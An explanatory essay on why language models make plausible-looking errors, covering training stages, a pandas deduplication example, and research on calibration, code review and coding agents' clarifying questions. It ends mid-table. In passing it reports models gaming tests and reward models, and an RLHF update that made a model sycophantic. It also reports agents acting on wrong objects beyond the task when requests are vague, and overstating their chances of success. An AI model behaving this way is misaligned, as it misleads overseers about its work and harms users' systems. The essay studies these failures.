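# Why models trained for plausible output make errors that look like correct work

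## What the claim says

Large language models produce text, including program code, one small piece at a time. Companies train them by adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well on some measure. People use these models to write software, clean up data and answer questions. Many of the models' mistakes are hard to see because the code runs or the table is tidy. A *plausible error* is a wrong output that has the form and surface quality of a correct one.

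One explanation of plausible errors circulates widely among programmers. It has three links.

Link 1, training: training pushes a model towards output that resembles good work, so its mistakes resemble good work too.

The second link in the claim is review. A reviewer compares the output with what they expect correct work to look like, and the model has learned those same expectations from its training material.

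The third link is that reviewers therefore catch the mistakes that violate their expectations and miss those that match them, so most of the errors that survive review match what reviewers expect.

The statement about survival is close to a truism on its own, because any filter lets through what it cannot detect. A spell-checker, for example, passes "form" where the writer meant "from". The other two links are more substantive, and either could fail. If most of a model's mistakes were obvious, reviewers would catch them easily. If reviewers checked by running the code and recounting the rows, the look of the output would matter little to them.

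### Three ways to get a customer table wrong

Suppose a shop owner gives a model the five-row table below and asks it to "remove duplicate customers". The owner wants to keep only the newest row for each person. The last three columns show which rows remain in the result the owner wants and in two wrong results.

| Row | Name | E-mail | Address | What the owner means | Exact copies removed | First row per e-mail |
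|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | ana@x | old | | stays | stays |
| 2 | Ana | ana@x | new | stays | stays | |
| 3 | Ben | family@y | | stays | stays | stays |
| 4 | Mia | family@y | | stays | stays | |
| 5 | Ben | family@y | | | | |

Row 5 is an exact copy of row 3. Ben and Mia are two people who share a family e-mail address.

The model will probably write a line or two of Python using pandas, a widely used library for handling tables. It may call `remove_duplicates`, a method pandas does not have, instead of `drop_duplicates`. Python then stops with an error message and produces no table. This is a *crash*, an output that fails visibly when someone runs it.

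The model might instead call `drop_duplicates()` with no arguments. By default, the method removes a row only if an earlier row matches it in every column. Row 5 disappears, but Ana still appears in two adjacent rows, which the owner notices at once. A result like this, which follows the words of a request but plainly fails its purpose, is an *over-literal error*.

The third possibility is `drop_duplicates(subset=["email"])`, which keeps the first row for each e-mail address, leaving rows 1 and 3. The table is tidy and no e-mail address occurs twice. But Mia is missing, and so is Ana's new postal address, so Ana's next parcel will go to the old one. This is a *misreading*, a competent solution to a task other than the one the user meant. The code would be right if "customer" meant "e-mail address".

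The misreading even looks better than the right answer, because family@y appears twice in the table the owner wanted, and someone glancing down the e-mail column might take that for a leftover duplicate. Adding `keep="last"` to the faulty line only partly fixes it, since that brings back Ana's new address but still drops Mia. To produce the wanted table, the code must compare name and e-mail together and keep the last match, which works only if newer rows are lower down. The owner mentioned none of this, so the request was *underspecified*, meaning that several different intentions would fit its words.

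The faulty line is also ordinary code. The pandas documentation for `drop_duplicates` uses a five-row table of instant noodles, and one of its examples correctly keeps the first row for each brand, leaving two rows.

### What training rewards

Developers train a model in stages that reward different things. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, usually a word or part of a word. This stage rewards the model for giving high probability to whatever text actually came next, with no separate check on whether a statement is true or a program works.

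*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example of a model fresh from pretraining completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, produced George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. It was continuing a web page. The right name came first because it was the likeliest continuation. For most common facts the likeliest continuation is also true, which is why pretraining produces useful models. The claim about plausible errors concerns the cases where the likeliest continuation is false.

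In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide all plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors. They argue that pretraining would lead a model to produce some of the errors even if its training text contained none. Their scheme makes every error plausible by definition, so the definition is not evidence that real errors look convincing. One of their examples of an error is a badly misspelled greeting.

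Developers next *fine-tune* the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of questions with good answers. The objective is still to predict the next piece of text. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training models to program, states that, as a result, fine-tuning a model on code rewards code that looks like the reference solution rather than code that runs.

The next stage is *preference training*, and its best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Lambert's account, people first compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate the human ratings by scoring any answer. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The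 score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for correctness, which nobody has measured directly.

Lambert points out that the preferred answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the others shown, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong. A rater choosing between the customer table that lists Ana twice and the tidy two-row table could easily pick the tidy one, and the reward model would learn from that choice.

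Preference is seldom the only training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company scores. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o. It began to withdraw the update three days after release because the model had become noticeably more eager to please, and it thought the clicks had probably contributed to the change.

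*Reward by tests* uses automatic checks instead of opinion. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the change as a move from "learning from examples" to "learning from outcomes". The Chinese company DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how this works for a reasoning model. The model gives its answer to a mathematical problem in a fixed format so that a simple rule can check it, and a compiler runs its programs against existing test cases. DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for these tasks because it had seen that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

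Training that rewards passing tests is the best objection to any account that explains plausible errors by "predicting likely text" alone. Code that crashes gets no reward, however idiomatic it looks, and ugly code that passes gets full reward. But a model can pass tests without doing the task as intended. *CodeForge-MA* used the share of tests passed as the reward, and the model repeatedly drifted into very short programs that exploited odd cases in automatically generated tests. A penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour stopped this. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models trained to write low-level code for graphics processors that passed the tests by calling ready-made functions instead of writing the code the task required. So test-based training can remove many errors and still leave some that pass every check, and those may be harder to spot than the ones it removed.

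### Spinellis's version of the argument

*Review* is the check that a person makes before an output takes effect. In the standard process for software, the author submits a change, an automatic system builds the program and runs its tests (*continuous integration*), and a colleague reads the change and approves it or sends it back. In a May 2026 blog post, *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that this process works badly when a model is the author.

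Spinellis begins by arguing that changing code used to test a programmer's understanding automatically, because a programmer who did not understand the code could not change it successfully. A reviewer of a model's change faces no such test. The change already works well enough to pass continuous integration, and the reviewer can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. The review then depends on how well people judge their own understanding, which Spinellis says they do poorly.

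Human programmers slip, forget, misapply rules, anchor on a first idea or misunderstand the specification. He believes a reviewer can probably detect most of the resulting faults by thinking differently from the author. But he writes that code from a language model looks plausibly correct even when it is faulty, because the model generates the most probable next tokens (pieces of text). Automation bias makes the problem worse because people accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than the case needs.

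Spinellis refers to research for only some of these steps. For people's poor judgement of themselves, he relies on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their ability, and on the illusion of explanatory depth, which researchers found by asking students to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. He himself suggests that this illusion "could well apply" to code. For automation bias, he refers to a study across several critical domains. He names no study for the central claim, that a model's faults look more correct than a person's and that reviewers therefore miss more of them. As he describes it, none of the research he mentions compared how many faults reviewers caught in a model's code and in a person's.

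The contrast with human error is also narrower than Spinellis makes it. His own list of human failings includes ambiguous specifications, and a colleague who took "customer" to mean "e-mail address" would write the same line of pandas as the model and also lose Mia. Continuous integration stops most crashes before review, so the remaining faults will tend to look plausible whoever wrote them. To support Spinellis's comparison, a study would have to show that reviewers miss a larger share of faults in a model's code than in human code that passed the same tests.

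Many programmers share his view. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, had a language model label the passages, and built a causal theory from the labels by hand. The theory proposes that "surface plausibility", their name for clean and idiomatic-looking code, makes reviewers look less deeply and so catch less. It also proposes that scepticism can compensate, as some programmers report reading a model's code line by line, the way they would read the work of an overconfident junior. The researchers describe the theory as unvalidated and treat their documents as argument rather than as a record of what happens in reviews. The study is good evidence that working programmers believe plausible-looking code gets less careful review, but much weaker evidence that it does.

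### Correct in whose eyes

Spinellis and the programmers in that sample both describe code that "looks correct", a phrase that doesn't specify who is reviewing the code or for how long. One programmer whom Agarwal and colleagues quote does specify the reviewer, saying that login code "looks correct" to anyone "who isn't specifically thinking adversarially". The same code may look wrong immediately to someone trying to break in.

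Time matters as much. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They gave reviewers three minutes for a question about a long text and ten minutes for a program, then compared the reviewers' judgments with a standard set by people who had no time limit. For programs, that standard was an average of 34 tests each, whereas reviewers in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. A *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer judges correct, therefore depends on both the errors and the review conditions, and it could fall if the same reviewers had more time.

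Knowledge of the subject can greatly change the detection rate, at least when the reviewers are models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude, a model from Anthropic, found all the textbook bugs in every run, including a wrong leap-year rule. Other bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a trade, such as code that spread an insurance premium over a fixed 365 days when the convention calls for the actual number of days. Across model families and kinds of bug, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. Five functions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that one reviewer can miss a bug that another catches every time.

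The same goes for the two-row customer table. An analyst with ten seconds to look for repeated e-mail addresses will accept it, but a shop assistant who served Mia yesterday will not, if she is shown it.

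## Why mistakes resemble the training data

A language model writes the pandas line for the shop owner's table one token, or piece of text, at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and a simple procedure picks one. The chain rule of probability turns these steps into a probability for the whole text:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

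Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. No factor represents whether the finished program does what the owner wants. Later training changes these probabilities, but the model still uses them to write both wrong and right programs.

### One wrong token

Suppose the model has already written `drop_duplicates(subset=["name", "email"], keep=`. The next token can be `"first"`, which wrongly keeps Ana's old address, or `"last"`, which keeps her new one. Say the model gives `"first"` a probability of 0.6, `"last"` 0.3, and everything else 0.1. If the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it writes `"first"` in about six runs out of ten. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes `"first"` every time.

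The *surprise* of a token is log2(1/p) bits, where p is its probability. The wrong token has a surprise of 0.74 bits and the right one 1.74, so the error is less surprising than the correction. The surprise of a text is the sum over its tokens, so if the rest of the program is equally probable either way, the wrong program's total is one bit lower. In a program of 200 tokens, that is a difference of 0.005 bits per token, which would be too small to notice in an average.

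The owner never wrote that the newest row should stay, so the probabilities reflect how programmers usually finish such a line.

Testing whether common text pulls a model away from the right answer requires tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on how common the text is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sentences in which each article had been swapped with the next word, and asked for the original order. In one sentence, GPT-4 moved both articles correctly but also wrongly changed "he takes more in" to "he takes in more", which is the more common order. Both models did better when the correct sentence was more probable. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cipher task in which GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. These models are old now, and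 the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But the cipher's rule was the same in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain except by a pull towards likely text.

### Human bugs look odd to a model

Before language models wrote much code, researchers used them to look for bugs in code written by people. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) collected 8,296 bug-fixing changes from the histories of ten Java projects. They treated the lines that a fix deleted as buggy and compared them with the other lines. Their language model, far simpler than today's, estimated each token's probability from how often short sequences occurred in the same file and in the project's other files. For every line, they calculated the average surprise per token, which they call entropy.

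Buggy lines were 0.80 to 0.84 bits more surprising to a language model than other lines. The gap was 1.67 to 1.80 bits for fixes that deleted at most two lines, where a deleted line was more likely to be the faulty one. Code also became less surprising when developers repaired it. In Netty, a networking library, one line called `setSuccess` where the same file elsewhere called `trySuccess`. The faulty line averaged 5.96 bits of surprise and the repaired one 1.34.

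Across all the fixes, the gap was small compared with the ordinary variation between lines, and many odd-looking lines are correct, such as the first use of a new variable. But after Ray and colleagues adjusted for the type of line, inspecting the most surprising 5% of the code scored more than twice as well as inspecting lines at random. A later test with larger models, *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024), was less encouraging. Entropy helped mainly for reordering the suspect code listed by other fault-finding tools, and even then not in every configuration.

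This method works because the detector did not write the code. A tired programmer who types `setSuccess` can easily produce a token to which the detector assigns a very low probability. When a model checks its own code, it is using the same probabilities it drew from to write that code. It would write a token with six bits of surprise about once in 64 opportunities, or never if it always chose the most probable token. So it seldom makes the kind of mistake it detects best, and it rates most of the mistakes it does make as ordinary.

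One of the human bugs also fit this pattern. A developer copied a line containing the name `maxChunkSize` into a new place and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line was familiar, so its surprise was low, and the fix raised it by 5.75 bits, whereas fixes to human bugs lowered surprise on average. If the argument about models is right, bugs like this should be much more common in model-written code.

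The argument is strongest when the same model writes the code and looks for mistakes in it. A detector trained on the project's own files, like the one from 2015, might still find a generic mistake unusual for that project. Model-written code is also not consistently more predictable than human code. *Between Lines of Code* (2024) found it more predictable, most of all in comments and spacing. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that the order depended on the model and the programming language. Human code was the least predictable in all three languages only after the researchers removed the effect of names.

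### Tests on code that models wrote

In an early direct test, *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used 16,899 bugs that Java developers had each fixed by changing a single statement. They gave several models the code that came before each bug and let them continue it. The largest model, a version of the OpenAI Codex model then used in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, reproduced the known bug exactly 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times. Codex also assigned the bugs and the fixes about the same probability, so its probabilities could not have been used to flag the bugs.

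That two-to-one ratio does not show how often Codex erred in general, because the collection contains only places where a person had already made a mistake. The remaining 10,180 completions matched neither version, and about 90% of those the researchers checked by hand were also wrong. Codex had rated these completions as less natural, so low naturalness gave some warning of the unfamiliar bugs but not of the familiar ones.

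Placing a comment before the line changed the result a good deal. With comments that another model had generated from the repaired code, exact fixes rose to 5,149 and exact bugs to 5,329, though these comments contained part of the answer. When the comments came from the buggy code, fixes still rose, but bugs rose by about the same number.

Newer models also repeat old bugs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models Java code up to the point of a historical bug and compared the next line each model wrote with the buggy and repaired versions. On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug. For GPT-4o the share was 83%. The study compared text and did not run the code, so a correct line written differently from the repair could have counted against a model. The bugs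 also came from a widely used public collection, so a model may have memorised some of them.

An error can resemble the training data without copying anyone's bug, as the line behind the two-row customer table does. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier research with mixed findings on whether models make the same mistakes as people. One group found that Codex shared common mistakes with human programmers, and another listed ten bug patterns that differ from human ones.

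The broadest recent test of the warning sign covers whole programs. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) ran four open models of seven to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on sets of programming tasks with automatic tests, including one of 164 short tasks and another of 1,140 longer tasks that use many software libraries. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a program.

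| Model | Short tasks, passed | Short tasks, failed | Library tasks, passed | Library tasks, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.897 | 0.920 |

On the short tasks, the models gave failing programs almost the same confidence as passing ones. On the library tasks, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder gave failing programs higher confidence than passing ones. Only 6.5% of CodeLlama's programs passed the library tasks. A random tenth of those programs would have included about seven that passed, but the tenth with the highest confidence included none.

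Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried 17 signals computed from the finished programs, including disagreement between repeated attempts and a second model's opinion. They scored each signal by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random failing program as riskier than a random passing one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best signal for each model and task set reached only 0.60 to 0.70, and which signal was best varied. On a third set of introductory tasks, keeping only CodeLlama's most confident tenth of programs raised the share that were correct from 46% to 66%, but the same filter did not improve OpenCoder's share.

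Raw token probabilities do little better at showing a reviewer which line is wrong. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had stronger models repair faulty programs with as few changes as possible, then checked whether low token probabilities marked the repaired lines. In one of GPT-4o's programs, the whole fault was a single `>=`. The AUC was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Small classifiers that used a language model's internal state did better, with 0.78 and 0.83, but their scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.67 on GPT-4o's programs from a set of tasks they had not trained on. So a model's internal state does hold some information about its errors that its token probabilities don't show, but that information is not yet easy to extract.

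Other findings give more support to uncertainty as a warning sign of errors. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found an association between higher entropy and less correct code. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the relationship depended on the model. Correct programs from a Qwen model clustered at low uncertainty, while correct and incorrect programs from a Llama model overlapped heavily in uncertainty.

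The token example shows how both kinds of result can arise. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model is unsure at that position, with an entropy of 1.3 bits. Had it given `"first"` 0.97, with 0.02 for `"last"` and 0.01 for the rest, the entropy would be about 0.2 bits and the same mistake would be almost undetectable from the probabilities. Probabilities can reveal errors that a model makes while unsure, but not those where nearly all its training text supports the wrong answer.

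Averaging uncertainty over a whole program makes errors harder to detect, because a program can be right in every token but one. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this "token fragility" and scores a program by its few most uncertain tokens instead of the average.

The experiments on token probabilities mostly used small open models. For larger models, researchers can instead ask how likely the model is to have succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports results from 100 hard software tasks. A GPT model estimated a 73% chance of success on average but succeeded on 35% of the tasks. The figures were 77% and 22% for a Gemini model, and 61% and 27% for a Claude model. The stated estimates clustered at high values for both successes and failures, so they failed to separate right from wrong in much the same way as token probabilities.

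### Why error-free text would still produce errors

So far the evidence shows that models often cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors must follow from this. They compare writing text with the seemingly easier job of judging it. Their judging test is a half-and-half mix of examples from the training text, all of them valid, and errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can sit this test. It answers "valid" if it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. Then

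error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, the misjudgement rate is the share of the test that it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. The bound holds for any model if the training text contains no errors.

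The proof starts with errors that the model classifies as valid. The model has given each of these a probability above 1/|E| and will write it at least that often. If the model classifies a valid text as an error, it has given that text a probability below this threshold. When δ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold roughly the total probability they should have. The valid texts among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so errors must have the rest. The factor of 2 cancels the half-and-half mix of valid texts and errors.

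For example, a birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E|, counted per question, is 2/364, or about 0.005. A model that misjudges a fifth of the test must then answer wrongly at least 39% of the time, minus δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, the model could improve its training score by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) leads to a rule of thumb for facts with no pattern behind them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

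The lower bound on a model's error rate is high only where the model cannot tell valid answers from invalid ones. Pretraining teaches spelling very well, so the bound for misspellings is close to zero, whereas a stranger's birthday has no pattern to learn. This suggests that the errors left after training will mainly be those that look correct to the model. Other people may still recognize them, as a friend of the stranger would spot the wrong date at once. The proof also assumes that it is settled which answers to a question are valid, but a request like "remove duplicate customers" does not specify that.

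The minimum error rate applies to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program which answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but is badly calibrated. Later training could move a model in that direction. They argue that it mostly doesn't, because of how developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a change to real software counts as correct if it passes the tests.

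Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and taking nine points off for each wrong answer. If a model is 60% sure of `keep="first"`, its expected score for guessing is 0.6 points under ordinary grading but −3 under the new rule, so it should ask the owner or abstain. The arithmetic is sound, but their evidence that grading causes the guessing is a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment. Changing the instructions alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Rathnasuriya and Yang explicitly let their models abstain, the models did not reliably do so on the tasks they got wrong.

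### Form and number

Most typical work is correct, so imitating it does not make most of a model's work wrong. Jesse and colleagues cite a count of one simple single-statement bug per 1,600 lines of Java, and a model that imitated such code perfectly would make those bugs no more often than people do. The pull towards typical text explains the form of a model's errors, but their number depends on other things, such as how hard a task is and how often it calls for something unusual. In tests by Gros and Devanbu, GPT-4o solved 85% of a set of short exercises and 24% of the tasks from real GitHub projects.

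Mistakes vary in how closely their form resembles correct work. For *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected 86,726 samples of model-written code that failed to compile or crashed when run. Gros and Devanbu had other models repair failed programs. Among those repaired, GPT-4o's failures on short exercises were near misses, with the repair replacing 7.5 tokens on average, about a sixth of the program. On a set of harder problems, the repair replaced 97 tokens, nearly half of the program.

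## How a vague request gets a competent answer to the wrong question

GPT-4o's near misses on short exercises were attempts at the right task that failed by a few tokens. The line of pandas that lost Mia needs no repair at all if the owner wanted one row per e-mail address. To describe that kind of failure, it helps to split an answer into two steps, choosing an intention and carrying it out:

p(output | request) = Σ p(intention | request) × p(output | intention, request)

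The sum runs over every intention that would fit the request. The formula doesn't imply that a model settles on a reading before it starts to write. In the pandas line, the choice happens within a few tokens. The code fits every reading of "duplicate customers" up to `drop_duplicates(` and only one after `subset=["email"]`.

*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) proposes a similar split for software teams, treating a request as a set of candidate changes from which a person or a policy selects one before any code is written. Its example is a request for something "asynchronous without breaking existing assistants". A program that returns its result directly and one that returns a job number to look up later could both arguably satisfy that request.

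A model's skill at programming mostly affects the second factor. Once it has taken "customer" to mean "e-mail address", a strong model writes the line correctly, might check that no address occurs twice, and reports that it removed three duplicate customers. The count is correct, since the table went from five rows to two. The code, the table and the report all agree, so a reviewer looking for a wrong variable name or a count that doesn't add up will find nothing. The mistake is that the table doesn't match what the owner wanted, and the owner's wish isn't written down anywhere.

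Better execution therefore raises the share of errors that are clean solutions to the wrong task. Suppose a model picks the owner's intended reading 55% of the time and carries out its chosen reading correctly 60% of the time. Out of 100 tables, 33 are right, 27 are clean solutions to the wrong task and 40 are botched. If correct execution rises to 95%, about 52 are right, 43 are clean solutions to the wrong task and 5 are botched. The owner is better off, but clean solutions to the wrong task have gone from 40% of the errors to 90%. This assumes that a model that executes better is no better at guessing what people mean, which is probably too pessimistic.

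### Who gets the wrong table

In an invented example, 100 shop owners send the same request. Of these, 55 want one row per e-mail address, 30 want one row per person, and 15 want only exact copies removed. The model gives the three readings the same probabilities, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and executes each one perfectly.

If the model always picks the most common reading, 45 of the 100 owners get the wrong table. If it samples a reading in proportion to the probabilities, it picks the one the owner meant with probability 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415, so on average 58.5 owners get the wrong table.

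| What the owner wants | Owners | Wrong tables, commonest reading | Wrong tables, sampled reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row per e-mail | 55 | 0 | 24.75 |
| One row per person | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| Exact copies removed | 15 | 15 | 12.75 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 58.5 |

No rule that sees only the request can average fewer than 45 errors per 100 requests, and always choosing the most common reading achieves that. But all of its errors affect owners with less common needs, who get the same wrong table if they run the request again. Sampling among the readings gives them some chance of the right table, though an owner who wants only exact copies removed still gets a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 45% for an owner who wants one row per e-mail address. These owners may also not know that their need is unusual, since "customer" obviously means a person to someone whose customers are mostly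 families.

The model's probability for each reading may also differ from the share of owners who want it. If 55 of 100 owners wanted one row per person and only 30 wanted one per e-mail address, a model that always chose the e-mail reading would be wrong for 70 of them.

### How often models ask

Instead of guessing, the model could ask the owner. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents do this. An *agent* here is a model that works in a loop, reading files and running commands until it considers the task finished. The study took 500 issues (fault reports and change requests) from SWE-bench Verified, a set that human annotators had checked for sufficient detail. GPT-4o then rewrote each issue with much of the detail removed.

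Without an instruction to interact, the agents almost never asked questions. In a second test, the researchers randomly gave agents either the full issue or the shortened one and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 81%, and Qwen 3 Coder on all of them. When the researchers instead told the agents that asking was critical to success, Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 18% of the shortened issues and asked unnecessarily on only 3% of the full ones. Qwen still never asked. Llama 3.1 asked on 94% of the shortened issues and 93% of the full ones, so whether it asked depended very little on whether anything was missing.

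When the researchers required the models to ask questions and had GPT-4o play a user who knew the full issue, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full issues, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. Sonnet 4 also needed 75 steps per task instead of 65. The shortened issues were vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include code snippets and error messages. Real issues might therefore be easier to solve, but their gaps might also be harder to notice.

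In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks that the models could mostly solve when given all the information. They removed one or two pieces of information from these tasks and compared agents with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. One set of tasks required various outside software tools, and another involved repairs to real software projects. A task counted as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

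| Model | Tool tasks: runs with a question | Tool tasks solved, without and with questions | Repair tasks: runs with a question | Repair tasks solved, without and with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

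Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 73% of runs on tool tasks but only 11% of runs on software repairs, where it solved as much without questions as with them. An agent repairing software can often recover a missing detail from the surrounding code. The two sets also differed in difficulty, since agents had failed every trial run on half of the incomplete tool tasks but on only 31 of the 100 incomplete repairs.

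Asking questions can improve a model's results, but it interrupts the user. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and gained the least per question, and a judging model found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any. Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that its user was a busy executive, and 266 when they told it that a supervisor was sitting beside it and waiting to help. Its average partial score rose by 16.7 points with the executive and 25.6 with the supervisor.

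It also matters whether a detail is vague or missing entirely. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. The word "customer" in the owner's request is similarly vague, so the request has no obvious gap.

Deleting a detail sometimes left a request that still looked complete. If a request for users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, it becomes a request for all users, which is a valid but different task. Of the 233 incomplete tasks that the researchers generated from a simulated software company, 18 were of this kind, and every run of a given task reached the same wrong result. They sensibly excluded these from a test of whether agents notice missing information. But for a user who forgot to mention the age range, these misreadings are the worst kind, because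 even repeating the task gives no warning.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on maintenance work such as deleting old branches and rolling back releases. They wrote 69 tasks in 32 versions each, changing only the wording. Agents asked a question in 1.7% of runs (DeepSeek-V4) to 44.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent). The *harness*, the program that surrounds the model and runs its commands, also greatly affected how often agents asked. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% inside another.

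Agents asked questions steadily more often as the wording made it less clear which object to act on, but the increase was uneven as the intended action became vaguer. In that case, the share of Claude Code runs with a question rose from 30% to 34% to 63%, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that can see four branches has an obvious question to ask, while a vague intention gives it nothing concrete to ask about. If that is right, agents will ask least often when a misreading is hardest to see.

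Agents in everyday use may ask more often than agents in experiments. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic usage study in which Claude Code paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. The comparison doesn't measure how many necessary questions Claude Code failed to ask.

### What happens when agents guess

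In the maintenance tasks, Ji and colleagues automatically checked which objects an agent had changed. They counted a run as an *overstep* if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. Depending on the agent, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted were oversteps.

When the request named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, and 9.6% touched a wrong object. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", 8.6% were correct and 75.1% touched a wrong object. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from the surroundings and acted on it without checking. Vagueness about the action lowered the correct share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Wording that placed the task on a shared production system, where mistakes are hard to undo, barely changed how often the agents acted.

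These rates come from a deliberately harsh test in which nobody approved the agents' individual commands. Even when the object was named exactly, agents went too far in 31.4% of the runs where they acted. Most of the models were also small. But the increase from 9.6% to 75.1% is hard to attribute to the models' general weakness, since the tasks stayed the same.

The most recent study separates unfinished work from finished work that is wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 tasks for *AM-Bench*, each in seven versions. One version is complete. In each of the others, either the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) are ambiguous or missing. The team ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. The table gives the share of runs that finished the intended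 task, the share that kept to its constraints, and the share that did both.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
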